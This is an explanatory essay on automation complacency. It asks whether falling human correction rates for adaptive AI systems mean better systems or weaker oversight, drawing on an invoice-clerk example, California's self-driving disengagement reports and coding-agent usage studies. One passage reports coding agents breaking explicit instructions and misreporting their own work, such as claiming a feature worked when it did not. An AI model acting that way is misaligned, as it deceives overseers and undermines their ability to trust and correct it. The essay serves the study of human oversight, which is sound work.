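# Automation complacency and declining human intervention in adaptive AI systems

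## Adaptive AI systems and the people who oversee them

An adaptive AI system adjusts its behaviour to fit the person using it. It may do this through training on that person's feedback, a stored memory of their preferences, or inference about what they intend in the current context. As the fit improves, the person has less to correct and makes fewer corrections. People also make fewer corrections when they check an automated system less than its real error rate and the stakes warrant, a habit researchers call automation complacency. A log of corrections can look the same in both cases, so it is hard to tell from the log whether a person who rarely steps in is still in charge of the system or has stopped watching it.

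An accounts clerk at a hypothetical mid-sized company oversees an AI assistant that processes 1,000 supplier invoices a month. The assistant reads each invoice as it arrives by email, enters the supplier, amount and due date, and assigns the cost to an account, a step accountants call coding. Coding determines whether a £400 bill from a hardware shop counts as building repairs, equipment or part of a particular customer's job. The clerk sees the draft and can change it before the company pays.

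Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* describes one such product, which monitors a mailbox for invoices, analyses them and drafts entries for people the company calls "agent supervisors" to review. The product aims for drafts that supervisors can finalise with few or no corrections. In its answers to common questions, Microsoft still tells users to always review the drafts, because the software cannot understand business context or judge accuracy as a person can.

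Coding invoices is harder than it looks. *More Than Meets the Eye* (2026), an essay from Northeastern University, cites varied documents, business rules that differ between companies, and incomplete or inconsistent records of the right answers. If two clerks coded the same supplier's bills differently last year, the records do not show who was right, and a correction may be one reasonable person overruling another. For the clerk's purposes, an error is therefore a draft that is wrong by the standard she would apply if she had time to think.

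### How the assistant comes to anticipate her

Suppose the assistant codes a courier firm's bill as an office expense in the first week. The clerk changes it to cost of sales, because the couriers deliver goods to customers. The next courier bill might be coded correctly for any of several reasons.

One is training, in which the developer collects pairs of drafts and corrected drafts and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the corrected version more likely. Nobody writes a rule about couriers, so the clerk has no list to check for what changed. The adjustment may also affect how the system handles other delivery firms, for better or worse. People's interactions with a system can feed its further training, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*.

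User edits can also be used to measure how well a system has learned. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) adds up the edit distance between the system's draft and the user's edited version over successive rounds. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. A lower total counts as better learning, but a bad draft that the user accepts unread scores zero, the same as a perfect one.

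Stored memory instead leaves the model unchanged and saves a note, which the assistant retrieves when the next courier bill arrives. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for AI agents that write software, an agent being a system that uses its own tools to carry out a task in many steps. When the user objects to something, a background process works out whether the objection should outlast the current task, where it applies and with what exceptions, and then reconciles it with the rules already stored. An objection whose scope stays unclear does not become an active rule. Scope would be the hard part in accounts too, because the clerk's change to one bill is consistent with a rule about this firm, all couriers, or only deliveries to customers.

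A stored rule also does not guarantee that the agent will change its behaviour. The agent may retrieve the correction, and even repeat it in its plan, but still finish the job the old way. Zhou and colleagues call this the access–compliance gap.

Some systems build their memory without explicit instruction. *Promptile* (2026) presents a tool that suggests reusable fragments for the prompts people write to AI systems. The tool records whether the user accepts, rejects, replaces or revises each fragment. When someone keeps making the same change, the tool saves the changed version and offers it first in similar situations. This is close to standard design advice. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) treats a correction as implicit feedback and asks designers to spare people from making the same one twice, though it also warns them never to rely on corrections to make up for poor results.

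Inference from context needs no history of corrections, so it can work on the first day and with a supplier new to the company. If a supplier writes that the attached invoice replaces Tuesday's, the assistant withdraws the earlier draft. If the clerk has spent the morning on the office move and a removal firm's bill arrives, the assistant fills in the code for that project. These inferences are guesses, and they go wrong when the context is misleading, for example if a fraudster sent the replacement invoice.

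One product can combine all of these. The clerk can't easily tell them apart, because she sees only that the drafts are increasingly like the ones she would have made.

### The older meaning of "adaptive"

Engineers were using "adaptive" in a different sense long before this. In adaptive automation, control of a task passes back and forth between person and machine while the system is running, according to criteria such as the operator's workload or performance, or a change in the surroundings. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, traces the idea to a 1974 University of Illinois project on artificial intelligence in the cockpit, sponsored by the US Air Force. The researchers found that the pilot and the computer sometimes chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action, which led them to ask why a task should belong permanently to either one.

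The criteria are essential to the definition. Inagaki gives the example of pilots who have prepared an automatic landing when air traffic control sends them to a runway without the equipment for one. They switch off the autopilot and fly by hand. Inagaki does not count this transfer of control as adaptive, because it helps neither performance nor workload and, if anything, makes the landing more stressful.

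Johnson, in *Teaming with Technology*, still uses "adaptive automation" in the older sense, to mean the dynamic reallocation of functions between people and autonomous agents. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012), in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, had already broadened the term. They treat reallocating tasks as only one kind of adaptation. A system may also change the timing of tasks, how it communicates with the user, or what information it shows, as when a car's map adds detail at city speeds. They describe adaptive systems generally as meeting users' changing needs, often without explicit instructions, which is close to the sense in which the clerk's assistant is adaptive.

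Her office could have both kinds. The assistant might normally wait for her approval but post invoices under £100 by itself whenever more than 200 are in the queue. Workload triggers this transfer of control, so it is adaptive automation in the engineers' sense, even if the assistant has learned nothing about her preferences. Her corrections would still drop in busy weeks because fewer drafts would reach her.

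### Forms and timing of intervention

An intervention is any act by which a person changes what the system does: rejecting its output, editing it, interrupting it, redirecting it, undoing its work or taking the task over. A correction is an intervention made because the system got something wrong. Many interventions are not corrections. For example, the clerk may hold back a valid payment because cash is short that week, or recode an invoice because the finance director reorganised the accounts that morning. Approving a draft unchanged is not an intervention, however closely she read it, so a log of interventions does not record careful reading that finds nothing to change.

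Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, also include flagging a case, escalating a decision, and retraining or redesigning the system. Flagging and escalating depend on somebody else. If the clerk flags a doubtful supplier and nobody reads the flag, the assistant carries on as before.

A system's design determines when a person can intervene. The middle levels of a ten-level scale of automation, which dates back to the engineers Sheridan and Verplank in 1978 and is reproduced by Inagaki, show how this varies. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level six, it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level seven, it acts and then informs the person, and at level eight, it informs the person only if asked. Moving from level five to level six changes what happens when the person doesn't respond. If the clerk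 is at lunch, the company pays the invoices instead of holding them until she returns.

| Moment | What the clerk can do | What happens if she does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action, approval required | Approve, edit or reject the draft | The invoice waits |
| Before the action, time-limited veto | Block the payment within the time allowed | The payment goes out |
| During the action | Halt a payment run partway, or finish it herself | The run completes |
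| After the action | Reverse an entry, reclaim a payment | The error stands until someone else finds it |
| Ahead of a whole class of actions | Set or tighten a limit, such as no payment above £5,000 without her | The existing limits stay in force |

Acting afterwards depends on the action being reversible. The clerk can reverse an entry in the books in a minute, but money sent to a fraudster may be gone for good. Interruption depends on the system's speed. The clerk can stop a payment run that takes an hour but has little chance of stopping one that takes two seconds. For fast systems, the last row of the table may be the only option left. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, illustrate this with a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. No driver could step in quickly enough, but a person who can adjust how readily the brakes trigger still has some control. They call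 this involvement anticipatory and distinguish it from ordinary design because the person can observe the system in use and revise the limits.

### Single steps, and the plan behind them

The courier correction concerned one step, but the clerk can also correct the assistant's goal. Suppose its instructions are to capture every discount for early payment. One week it finds 40 qualifying invoices, averaging £2,000, and drafts immediate payments for all of them. Each draft is correct, so a clerk who checks them one at a time has no reason to reject any. But together they would take £80,000 out of an account that also has to cover wages on Friday. The clerk can fix this with a single instruction to pay on the due date until further notice.

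That instruction changes 40 payments and the courier correction changed one bill, but a log that counts interventions records each as one. The count alone therefore doesn't measure how much a person is steering the system.

Some systems learn separately from different kinds of user edits. *DoubleAgents* (2025) describes an assistant that arranges events by email. It analyses the user's edits to plans and actions, such as removing two people from a list of invitees, separately from edits to the style of its messages, such as changing "Best regards" to "Thanks".

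Access to the plan also varies with the design. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five user roles, ordered by increasing agent autonomy: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A collaborator can edit the agent's plan directly and take over its work at any time. A consultant can pause the agent and ask for changes, but may have no way to take over. An approver can see the plan but is not asked to comment on it, and only deals with obstacles and signs off on consequential actions. An observer can read the activity logs and use an emergency off-switch. The approver therefore has a say over selected steps but no longer over the plan, so the 40 early payments would get past someone in this role.

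Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. Developers can build a very capable assistant that still prompts the clerk for input before every action. She may therefore intervene less after an update simply because the new version prompts her less often.

### Approver, monitor, reviewer

The clerk approves when the assistant can't act until she agrees. She monitors when the assistant works by itself while she watches, ready to step in. She reviews when she checks finished work, such as a sample of 50 posted invoices.

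Baum and Laux distinguish approving from monitoring by causal role. The approver is a "gate", because the process yields no decision without her contribution. The monitor is a "switch", who can redirect a process that runs without her. They class the reviewer with the monitor because she also corrects from outside, but she does so after a delay, so her findings mostly shape what the system does next time. One person can hold all of these positions. The clerk might approve payments above £5,000, monitor the daily run of smaller ones and review a sample each week. She is usually also the assistant's user, a double role that Mitchell and colleagues point out. As a user she wants the queue empty by five o'clock, but as an overseer she is supposed to slow down whenever something looks odd.

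Gaube and colleagues list what a person assigned to oversee a system needs in order to intervene, including permission, relevant skill, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation. A clerk who spots a wrong payment but has no right to stop the payment run holds the role of monitor without being able to intervene. Philosophers and lawyers use the term "meaningful human control" for a condition stronger than holding the role. It requires that the system's behaviour respond to the relevant human reasons and that people able to understand that behaviour can be held responsible for it.

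*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine kinds of reason for having a person in the loop. Several have little to do with accuracy, such as slowing a process down, protecting jobs, or showing that somebody has done something about the risk. Four purposes matter most for the clerk.

The obvious reason to have a person oversee an AI system is to catch errors. Crootof and colleagues cite the system Michigan used to charge people with unemployment fraud. A later audit found that 93% of its findings were wrong when no person was involved, compared with 44% when a person reviewed the case. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and 44% is still a high error rate.

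A second purpose of human approval is authority. The company wants a person to commit its money, just as armed forces may want a person to authorise the use of a weapon. An approval can serve that purpose even when every draft is right.

Feigh and colleagues observe that the party assigned to a task need not be the one responsible for its outcome, and that splitting the two creates new work in monitoring and coordination. The clerk, for example, is responsible for the invoices that the assistant codes. This is fair if she has the time, information and power to decide. Without them, she may be what the researcher M. C. Elish named a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure and so shields the system and those who built or bought it.

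Finally, she supplies feedback. Her corrections are the material from which the assistant learns her preferences, and they become scarcer as it learns.

A clerk using an AI assistant corrects 98 of 1,000 invoices in her first month and 20 of 1,000 in her sixth. She presses the same approve button in both months. These figures alone do not show why she corrects fewer invoices.

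## What a falling rate of corrections can mean

Most of the clerk's 98 corrections in the first month fixed drafts that were wrong, but the rest changed drafts that were already right. For example, she moved a bill to another department because she misremembered who had ordered the goods. Her monthly total therefore depends on how often the assistant errs, how many of its errors she corrects, and how often she changes a correct draft.

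Call the error rate e, the share of drafts that are wrong. The catch rate, h, is the share of those errors that she corrects. The false-correction rate, f, is the share of right drafts that she wrongly changes. Her intervention rate, r, is the sum of the two kinds of correction:

r = e·h + (1 − e)·f

The errors she lets through make up a share e(1 − h) of all drafts. They end up in the company's books or its bank statement, and they add nothing to r.

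The catch rate is itself a product, h = l·d, where l is the chance that she looks at a wrong draft properly and d is the chance that she recognises and corrects the error once she looks. A new clerk who reads every draft but knows little about sales tax has a high l but a low d for tax errors, while the reverse is true of an expert who approves most of the queue unread.

The formula leaves out interventions that are not corrections, and corrections that replace one wrong code with another. Both would add to the count in a real log.

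### Three ways to get from 98 corrections to 20

Suppose that in the first month the assistant gets 10% of its 1,000 drafts wrong. The clerk reads them all, corrects 80 of the 100 wrong drafts and needlessly changes 18 of the 900 right ones. The clerk therefore makes 98 corrections and misses 20 errors. By the sixth month, the number of corrections could fall to about 20 in three different ways.

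| Per 1,000 invoices | Month one | Month six: better system | Month six: less checking | Month six: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate (e) | 10% | 1.25% | 10% | 4% |
| Catch rate (h) | 80% | 80% | 15% | 40% |
| False-correction rate (f) | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Errors corrected | 80 | 10 | 15 | 16 |
| Right drafts changed | 18 | 9.9 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Total corrections | 98 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 19.8 |
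| Errors let through | 20 | 2.5 | 85 | 24 |

If the system has improved and the clerk still reads every draft, she misses 2.5 errors. If the system is no better and she now opens one draft in four, reading so quickly that she recognises only 60% of the errors in those drafts, she catches 0.25 × 0.6, or 15%, of all errors and misses 85.

In the last column, the assistant makes 60% fewer errors than it did at the start, and the clerk still catches the same share of errors in the drafts she opens, but she opens only half the drafts. As a result, she lets 24 errors through, up from 20 in the first month, even though the assistant has improved. To keep the number at 20, she would have to catch half of the assistant's 40 errors.

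Her catch rate can also fall because the remaining errors are harder, even if her habits don't change. Suppose 60 of the first month's 100 errors were obvious and she caught them all, while the other 40 were subtle and she caught half. The assistant then learns to avoid the obvious errors. She reads as carefully as before and still catches 20 of the 40 subtle ones, so her catch rate drops from 80% to 50%. The company is no worse off, and it would be unfair to call her complacent.

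In all these totals, a miscoded purchase of envelopes and a payment to a fraudster each count as one error, so a month with 24 trivial errors may cost less than a month with a single serious error.

### The number that is missing

The clerk's manager sees about 20 corrections in every version of the sixth month. That count gives one equation with three unknowns, e, h and f, and many combinations of values satisfy it.

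The manager could learn a little more by rechecking the drafts that the clerk changed. About 10 of the 20 changes would have been necessary if only the system had improved, 15 if the clerk were only checking less, and 16 if both were true. These figures would be misleading as a test of the clerk, because she would look worst in the month when she was checking most carefully and the system was making few errors for her to correct. The results of 15 and 16 are also too close to tell apart, although the clerk would have missed 85 errors in the first case and 24 in the second.

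To work out how many errors the clerk missed, the manager needs to know her catch rate, h, which is the share of errors she corrects. If she corrected c errors, there were c/h in all, and she missed c(1 − h)/h of them. Ten corrected errors at a catch rate of 80% imply 2.5 missed, while 15 at a catch rate of 15% imply 85. The manager can't work out h from the corrections alone. Someone has to examine the drafts the clerk approved, or plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the drafts and see whether she catches them.

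The same gap appears in records of real use. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which software developers worked with AI coding agents. Developers kept 65.0% of the agent's code in sessions where it wrote nearly all the code they saved, and 55.9% where they wrote some themselves. The researchers note that the higher figure may reflect better output or less scrutiny.

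### Falls with other causes

Corrections can also become rarer when neither the assistant's skill nor the clerk's care has changed.

Corrections may fall because the work gets easier. Suppose half of the first month's invoices came from regular suppliers, where the assistant errs 2% of the time, and half from new ones, where it errs 18% of the time. The assistant makes 100 errors that month. If 950 of the sixth month's invoices come from regular suppliers, the same assistant makes 28 errors, and the same clerk corrects about 22 of them.

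The correction rate may fall because different people are reviewing the drafts. Suppose the clerk hands 900 of her 1,000 invoices to a new colleague who changes 1% of drafts, while she keeps changing 9.8% of the remaining 100. The office then records about 19 corrections instead of 98, although nobody has started checking less. The new colleague may be missing many errors, or may have been given the simplest invoices.

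A default setting can have the same effect. Suppose the company lets the assistant post every invoice under £250 by itself, and 800 of the 1,000 fall below that line. The clerk reads the other 200 as carefully as ever and makes about 20 corrections. If the assistant errs equally often on small invoices, 80 errors now go through unchecked, along with the four she misses among the rest. The result is almost identical to the "less checking" month, but the company's decision caused it. Dividing her corrections by the 200 drafts she saw shows that her own correction rate is still about 10%.

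Finally, she may move from correcting steps to correcting plans, so that one instruction replaces 30 corrections. A log that doesn't count instructions would leave out even that one. The measured rate depends heavily on what counts as a correction. Baumann and colleagues found that developers interrupted the coding agent in 4.5% of turns, but the figure rose to about half when the researchers also counted messages that corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure.

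### California's disengagement reports

Regulators have tried to learn about a technology from counts of human intervention. From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report each year how far the cars drove in autonomous mode and how often they "disengaged", or left that mode.

According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a disengagement in a car with a test driver was defined as an event in which either the technology detected its own failure or safe operation required the driver to take immediate manual control. In a car without a driver, it was a deactivation required for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public.

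Companies had to decide which takeovers safety "required". Waymo (2016), the self-driving car company, told the state that its cars left autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, but it reported 124 disengagements over 635,868 miles. It instructed its drivers to take over whenever they had any doubt, and for reasons as minor as a smoother ride. Engineers judged which takeovers mattered for safety by replaying them in a simulator that predicted what the car would have done without the driver.

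California's accounts of the rule differ. Waymo quoted the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) as saying the definition would spare companies from reporting "each common or routine disengagement". Years later, the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for its new rules described the old requirement as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. A company that followed the broad reading would have looked far worse than one that followed the narrow reading, even if their cars were identical.

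A fall in total disengagements can also overstate the decline in human intervention, as Waymo's figures show. Its rate fell by 75% in a year, from 0.8 to 0.2 disengagements per 1,000 miles. Most of that fall came from handovers that the cars began after detecting a fault, which dropped from 0.64 to 0.07 per 1,000 miles. Reported takeovers that the drivers began themselves, the kind of intervention that matters for the clerk, fell by only about a fifth, from 0.16 to 0.13.

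Comparisons between companies were worse. *Could Disengagement Reports Indicate Evolution of Autonomous Vehicles?* (2025) examined 12 companies' reports from 2015 to 2022. It counted 83,423 disengagements for Apple, five-sixths of the total, and 1,181 for Waymo, although Waymo had operated about seven times as many vehicles. Differences in technology may explain part of this gap, but the study found that companies set different reporting thresholds and that drivers differed in how readily they took over. In the formula's terms, a cautious driver raises both h and f, so a company could lower its rate by hiring drivers who were slower to react.

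*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports that some manufacturers left out manual disengagements they considered unnecessary. It also notes that a company testing a new component should expect a different rate from one testing a finished system. If a car nearly hit someone and the driver did nothing, there was no disengagement to report, so the count left out missed errors, as the clerk's log does.

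*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo et al., 2026) argues that the problem extends to logs from any deployed AI system. A log can be accurate and still be a poor basis for ranking systems, because the systems may have had different opportunities to fail, worked in different conditions, or recorded different things. The paper proposes that anyone comparing systems first state what ability they are comparing, how much exposure each system had, in what conditions, and how events were recorded. For example, the correction rates of two accounts offices, both 2%, would not be comparable if one office handled builders' handwritten invoices and the other handled electricity bills, or if only one logged the changes its clerks made after posting.

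The reports still have some value. The 2025 study found that the average distance between disengagements grew by about 1,100 km a year, and it suggests that inconsistent reporting cannot explain the whole trend. A decline in disengagements within one company, on similar roads and under a stable reporting policy, would be better evidence than a ranking of companies. But the study acknowledges that outsiders do not know how each company's reporting policy changed.

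When California's DMV released the last disengagement reports under the old rule in February 2026, it described them as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies" (*Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles*, 2026). The reports omitted testing in simulation, on private roads and in other states. They also omitted cars operating under a deployment permit, so a company's most mature service could disappear from the record just as the public began to use it.

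On 28 April 2026, California adopted new rules that dropped disengagement reports. The companies had lobbied for this, arguing that many disengagements were discretionary or routine. The California DMV agreed that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now file monthly reports of each time a test driver took over in response to a system failure, defined as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. They must report these takeovers "irrespective of the results of simulations", so a company cannot leave out a failure because its simulator predicted a harmless outcome.

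Companies testing driverless cars must report immobilisations, in which a car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue without a person driving or retrieving it. They must also report the miles driven, crashes, and hard braking during tests on roads with a limit of at least 35 mph. Hard braking means slowing by at least 3 metres per second, with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. The new reporting duties start 120 days after the rules take effect, and most also apply to deployed cars.

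The new takeover count still depends on the driver noticing the failure and the company classifying it correctly. Hard braking and crashes can occur without the driver stepping in, so they help find problems the driver missed. In an accounts office, duplicate payments and complaints from unpaid suppliers are rough equivalents, although they reveal only some errors, and often late.

### The argument that control is being lost

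The worry about adaptive AI systems goes beyond the ambiguity of a log. It can be set out as four premises:

1. As people use an adaptive AI system, they correct it less often.
2. They do so partly because they check it less.
3. People who check less miss errors that matter.
4. An overseer who would miss such errors has only nominal control.

If all four premises are true, people lose some control over these systems as the systems adapt to them, even if nobody decides to give it up. Oversight is nominal when a person is formally in charge but would not notice, or could not stop, an important error. Each premise needs its own evidence, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the next.

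A fall in a company's average correction rate is weak evidence that people correct a system less as they use it. To test that claim, researchers would need to follow the same people over time, doing comparable work under the same settings and with the same definition of an intervention. They would also need to count instructions that change a whole plan. If the decline then disappeared, the argument for complacency would lose its first premise.

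A correction log does not record l, the chance of looking, so it cannot show by itself whether people check less. Better evidence would be how often people open the original invoice, how long they spend on it and what they look at. Experimenters could also hold the system's error rate fixed while people gain experience with it, so that a drop in checking could not be a response to fewer errors. The word "partly" makes this premise fairly easy to satisfy, since it is true even if improvement explains most of the decline.

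Testing the claim about missed errors requires separate catch rates for different kinds of error, because an average can hide a sensible division of effort. The clerk might stop reading stationery bills but still examine every change to a supplier's bank details. Her overall catch rate would fall, but she might miss nothing important. The premise would be stronger if people who checked less also missed more of the costly errors, and weaker if they reliably kept checking for those.

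Even then, the total number of missed errors might fall. Suppose the assistant's error rate falls to 1% and the clerk's catch rate to 40%. She now misses six errors per 1,000 invoices, down from 20. If a faulty update later returns the error rate to 10% and she still checks as little, she will miss 60. The number of missed errors measures current harm, but not how much harm would follow if the system got worse, which depends partly on the catch rate. The argument is mainly about that future harm, so a good record so far does not refute it.

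Experiments alone cannot establish the last premise, because it is partly about what control means. Someone who accepts everything else might say that the clerk remains in control if she sets the payment limits, would notice an unusual bank balance and can switch the assistant off. The relevant evidence would be whether she or anyone else later discovers an error she missed, how soon, and whether they can still undo the damage and change how the system works.

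## Whether people correct AI agents less as they use them more

Most of the evidence on the first premise comes from software developers. Coding agents edit files and run commands on a developer's computer, and their logs record what the agent did and when the user stepped in. Developers are not typical overseers, though, because they can run the agent's code to see whether it works, while the clerk has no such test for an invoice.

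### Approving less, interrupting more

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. For most of the period covered here, it asked for permission before each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares users who signed up after 19 September 2025 by how many sessions they had completed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 did so in over 40%.

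Interruptions also became more common with experience. Anthropic counts them per turn, which starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

Anthropic attributes both trends to a change of strategy. New users approve each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The company concludes that they "aren't necessarily abnegating oversight". The clerk would make the same change if she stopped approving drafts one by one and watched the payment run instead. But the technology news site The Decoder wrote that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

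Counting interruptions per turn may even hide a fall in interruptions per action. Suppose a new user's turns average 5 actions and an experienced user's average 12. If the new user interrupts 5% of turns and the experienced user 9%, the new user interrupts once per 100 actions and the experienced user 0.75 times. The experienced user would interrupt nearly twice as large a share of turns, but a quarter less often per action. Anthropic later measured turns of about these lengths among novices and experts at a task, but a new user of Claude Code can be an expert programmer, so the calculation only illustrates the problem.

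People often interrupt agents for reasons other than correcting them. In a sample of 500,000, people stopped the agent 32% of the time to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% of the time because it was slow, had hung or was doing too much. Others stopped it because they had all the help they needed, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task.

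The agent also stops on its own to ask questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and the gap between its questions and people's interruptions widened as tasks got harder. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35% of stops, was to offer a choice between approaches. The user's answer can redirect the whole job, but it doesn't count as an interruption. If the invoice assistant asked the clerk whether a courier had carried customers' goods or office post, her answer would settle the coding without her correcting anything. Anthropic warns that the agent may ask needless questions or ask at the wrong moments. Baumann and colleagues found far fewer questions in their Claude Code sessions. The agent asked in about 3% of turns, slightly less often than users interrupted.

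Anthropic has less detail on the agents that other businesses build with its models. A person was involved in some way in 87% of these agents' actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and experienced users may also assign more of the complex tasks. Some businesses may check the results later, which Anthropic can't see.

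Anthropic's staff intervened in Claude Code's work an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Over the same months, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The drop in interventions is therefore more likely to reflect a better system than neglect, although the average would also fall if sessions became shorter. The staff were probably not giving the agent easier work, because many engineers told Anthropic in interviews that they started with simple tasks and gradually delegated more complex ones.

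All these figures concern the models of one company, Anthropic, which sells the product it is studying. Anthropic cautions that its Claude Code findings may not apply to work other than software.

### Pushback in nearly half of turns

Baumann and colleagues' SWE-chat dataset covers several companies' agents from January to September 2026, though about 69% of its sessions come from Claude Code. Its logs come from developers who agreed to publish them. These developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns.

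That share stayed roughly level over the whole period, and so did the share of turns that users interrupted. Meanwhile, sessions in which the agent wrote over 99% of the saved code grew from under 20% of the total in February to over 50% in recent months. People who left all the code to the agent pushed back about as often as those who shared the writing or did all of it themselves.

This is the best evidence against a general decline in correction, but it has several weaknesses. The definition of pushback also covers users who simply changed their requirements. A language model did the labelling, and it agreed with human judges about which messages were pushback on 79% of a sample of 100. The contributors also changed, as the number of software projects grew from 205 in April to 707 in September. A steady average could therefore combine long-standing users who object less with newcomers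 who object more. The dataset also omits the most complete rejections, the sessions in which a developer threw away everything the agent had done.

People can push back often without objecting to the right things. An automated scanner found that sessions in which the agent wrote nearly everything added 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines of saved code, compared with 0.15 in sessions with shared writing. People pushed back at about the same rate in both kinds of session.

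Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, did find a decline. They searched 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects for breakdowns revealed by a developer's correction or objection. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the rate of these breakdowns fell by about 0.8 per 100 user messages each month. Misdiagnosed problems and faulty code made up a shrinking share of them, while a growing share involved agents that broke an explicit instruction or misreported their own work, for example by announcing that a feature worked when it didn't.

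Part of the decline may reflect a shift from code editors to terminals. Developers who used an agent inside a code editor had 13.2 breakdowns per 100 messages, compared with 5.1 for those who typed commands in a terminal, and the terminal sessions came mostly from the later months. The agents also improved over the same period, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. Their method depends on complaints, so it misses small faults that developers quietly repair or never notice.

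The two studies report very different rates, although more than two-thirds of Tang and colleagues' terminal sessions come from an earlier release of SWE-chat. One study finds pushback in 46 of every 100 turns, while Tang and colleagues find about 5 breakdowns per 100 messages. They count each breakdown once, however many messages the developer spends on it, and they discarded nearly half of their candidate cases because the conversation did not support them. Neither rate is wrong, but comparing them would falsely suggest that corrections fell ninefold.

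### Single actions and whole plans

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts for single actions but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people click through by reflex. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention after many such requests. But the approval rate alone can't establish this, because if 3% of the requests were objectionable, someone who read every one carefully would also approve 97%. Anthropic published the figure while announcing that an automated check would replace most of the prompts, so it had a reason to stress how little the prompts achieve. Its experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who each encountered one planted dangerous command,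 is better evidence of whether people pay attention.

The 39% also needs careful interpretation. Users may reject a plan to refine it, or because reading it made them realise they wanted something else. People who ask for a plan may also be more careful than average, or have harder tasks. Still, people stepped in at the same point in Baumann and colleagues' logs. Finishing a plan made up only 0.1% of the agent's actions overall, but it was the agent's last action in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted. A plan is easier to judge than a string of commands, and it is easy to change before the work has begun. The clerk would have had the same advantage if the assistant had shown her, before drafting the payments, that it intended to pay 40 invoices early.

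Many users have arranged not to see the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. As a result, the 97% comes disproportionately from people who still see prompts, and they may be more cautious than those who got rid of them.

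Users have kept more control over what the agent is trying to do than over how it does it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what would count as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

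The same study found that a typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while one from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. The language model judged people's expertise at the specific task by how precisely they gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they tended to correct the agent or be corrected by it. An accountant who has never programmed can therefore rate as an expert if she tells the agent exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce. Instructions like hers let the agent work for longer on its own, so a long run without intervention can result from good direction.

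However, much of the gap has other sources. After controlling for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, Anthropic found 9% more actions per prompt for each step up its five-point scale of expertise. That compounds to about 40% from the lowest rating to the highest, compared with an unadjusted gap of 140%. Because the ratings are partly based on corrections, these data can't show whether experts correct the agent more than novices do.

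### Evidence from ordinary conversations

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes outside studies by groups at Stanford and Oxford and by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group analysed about 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026, but saw only summary categories and counts. METR is estimating how much time coding agents save. The Oxford group is studying how people feel while using Claude. Its early results link pushback to occasions when Claude refused or disagreed, so some pushback is an argument with the assistant rather than the correction of an error. METR and the Oxford group were still writing up their work in August.

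The Stanford study, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), is the most relevant to oversight. It examined 249,834 conversations on the Claude.ai website, which excludes Claude Code. In 72% of them, the person led and the AI assisted. Some friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, occurred in 49.7%. In 78.7% of the conversations with friction, users actively responded to it, for example by correcting a misunderstanding or rewording the request.

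People also mainly used the output unchanged in 21% of conversations about trivial, reversible tasks, compared with 13% of those about high-stakes tasks, such as legal or financial matters that are hard to undo. They substantially reworked it most often on tasks one level below the highest stakes, in 60% of conversations, compared with 52% at the highest level. Requests for explanation rose from 11% to 21% between those two levels.

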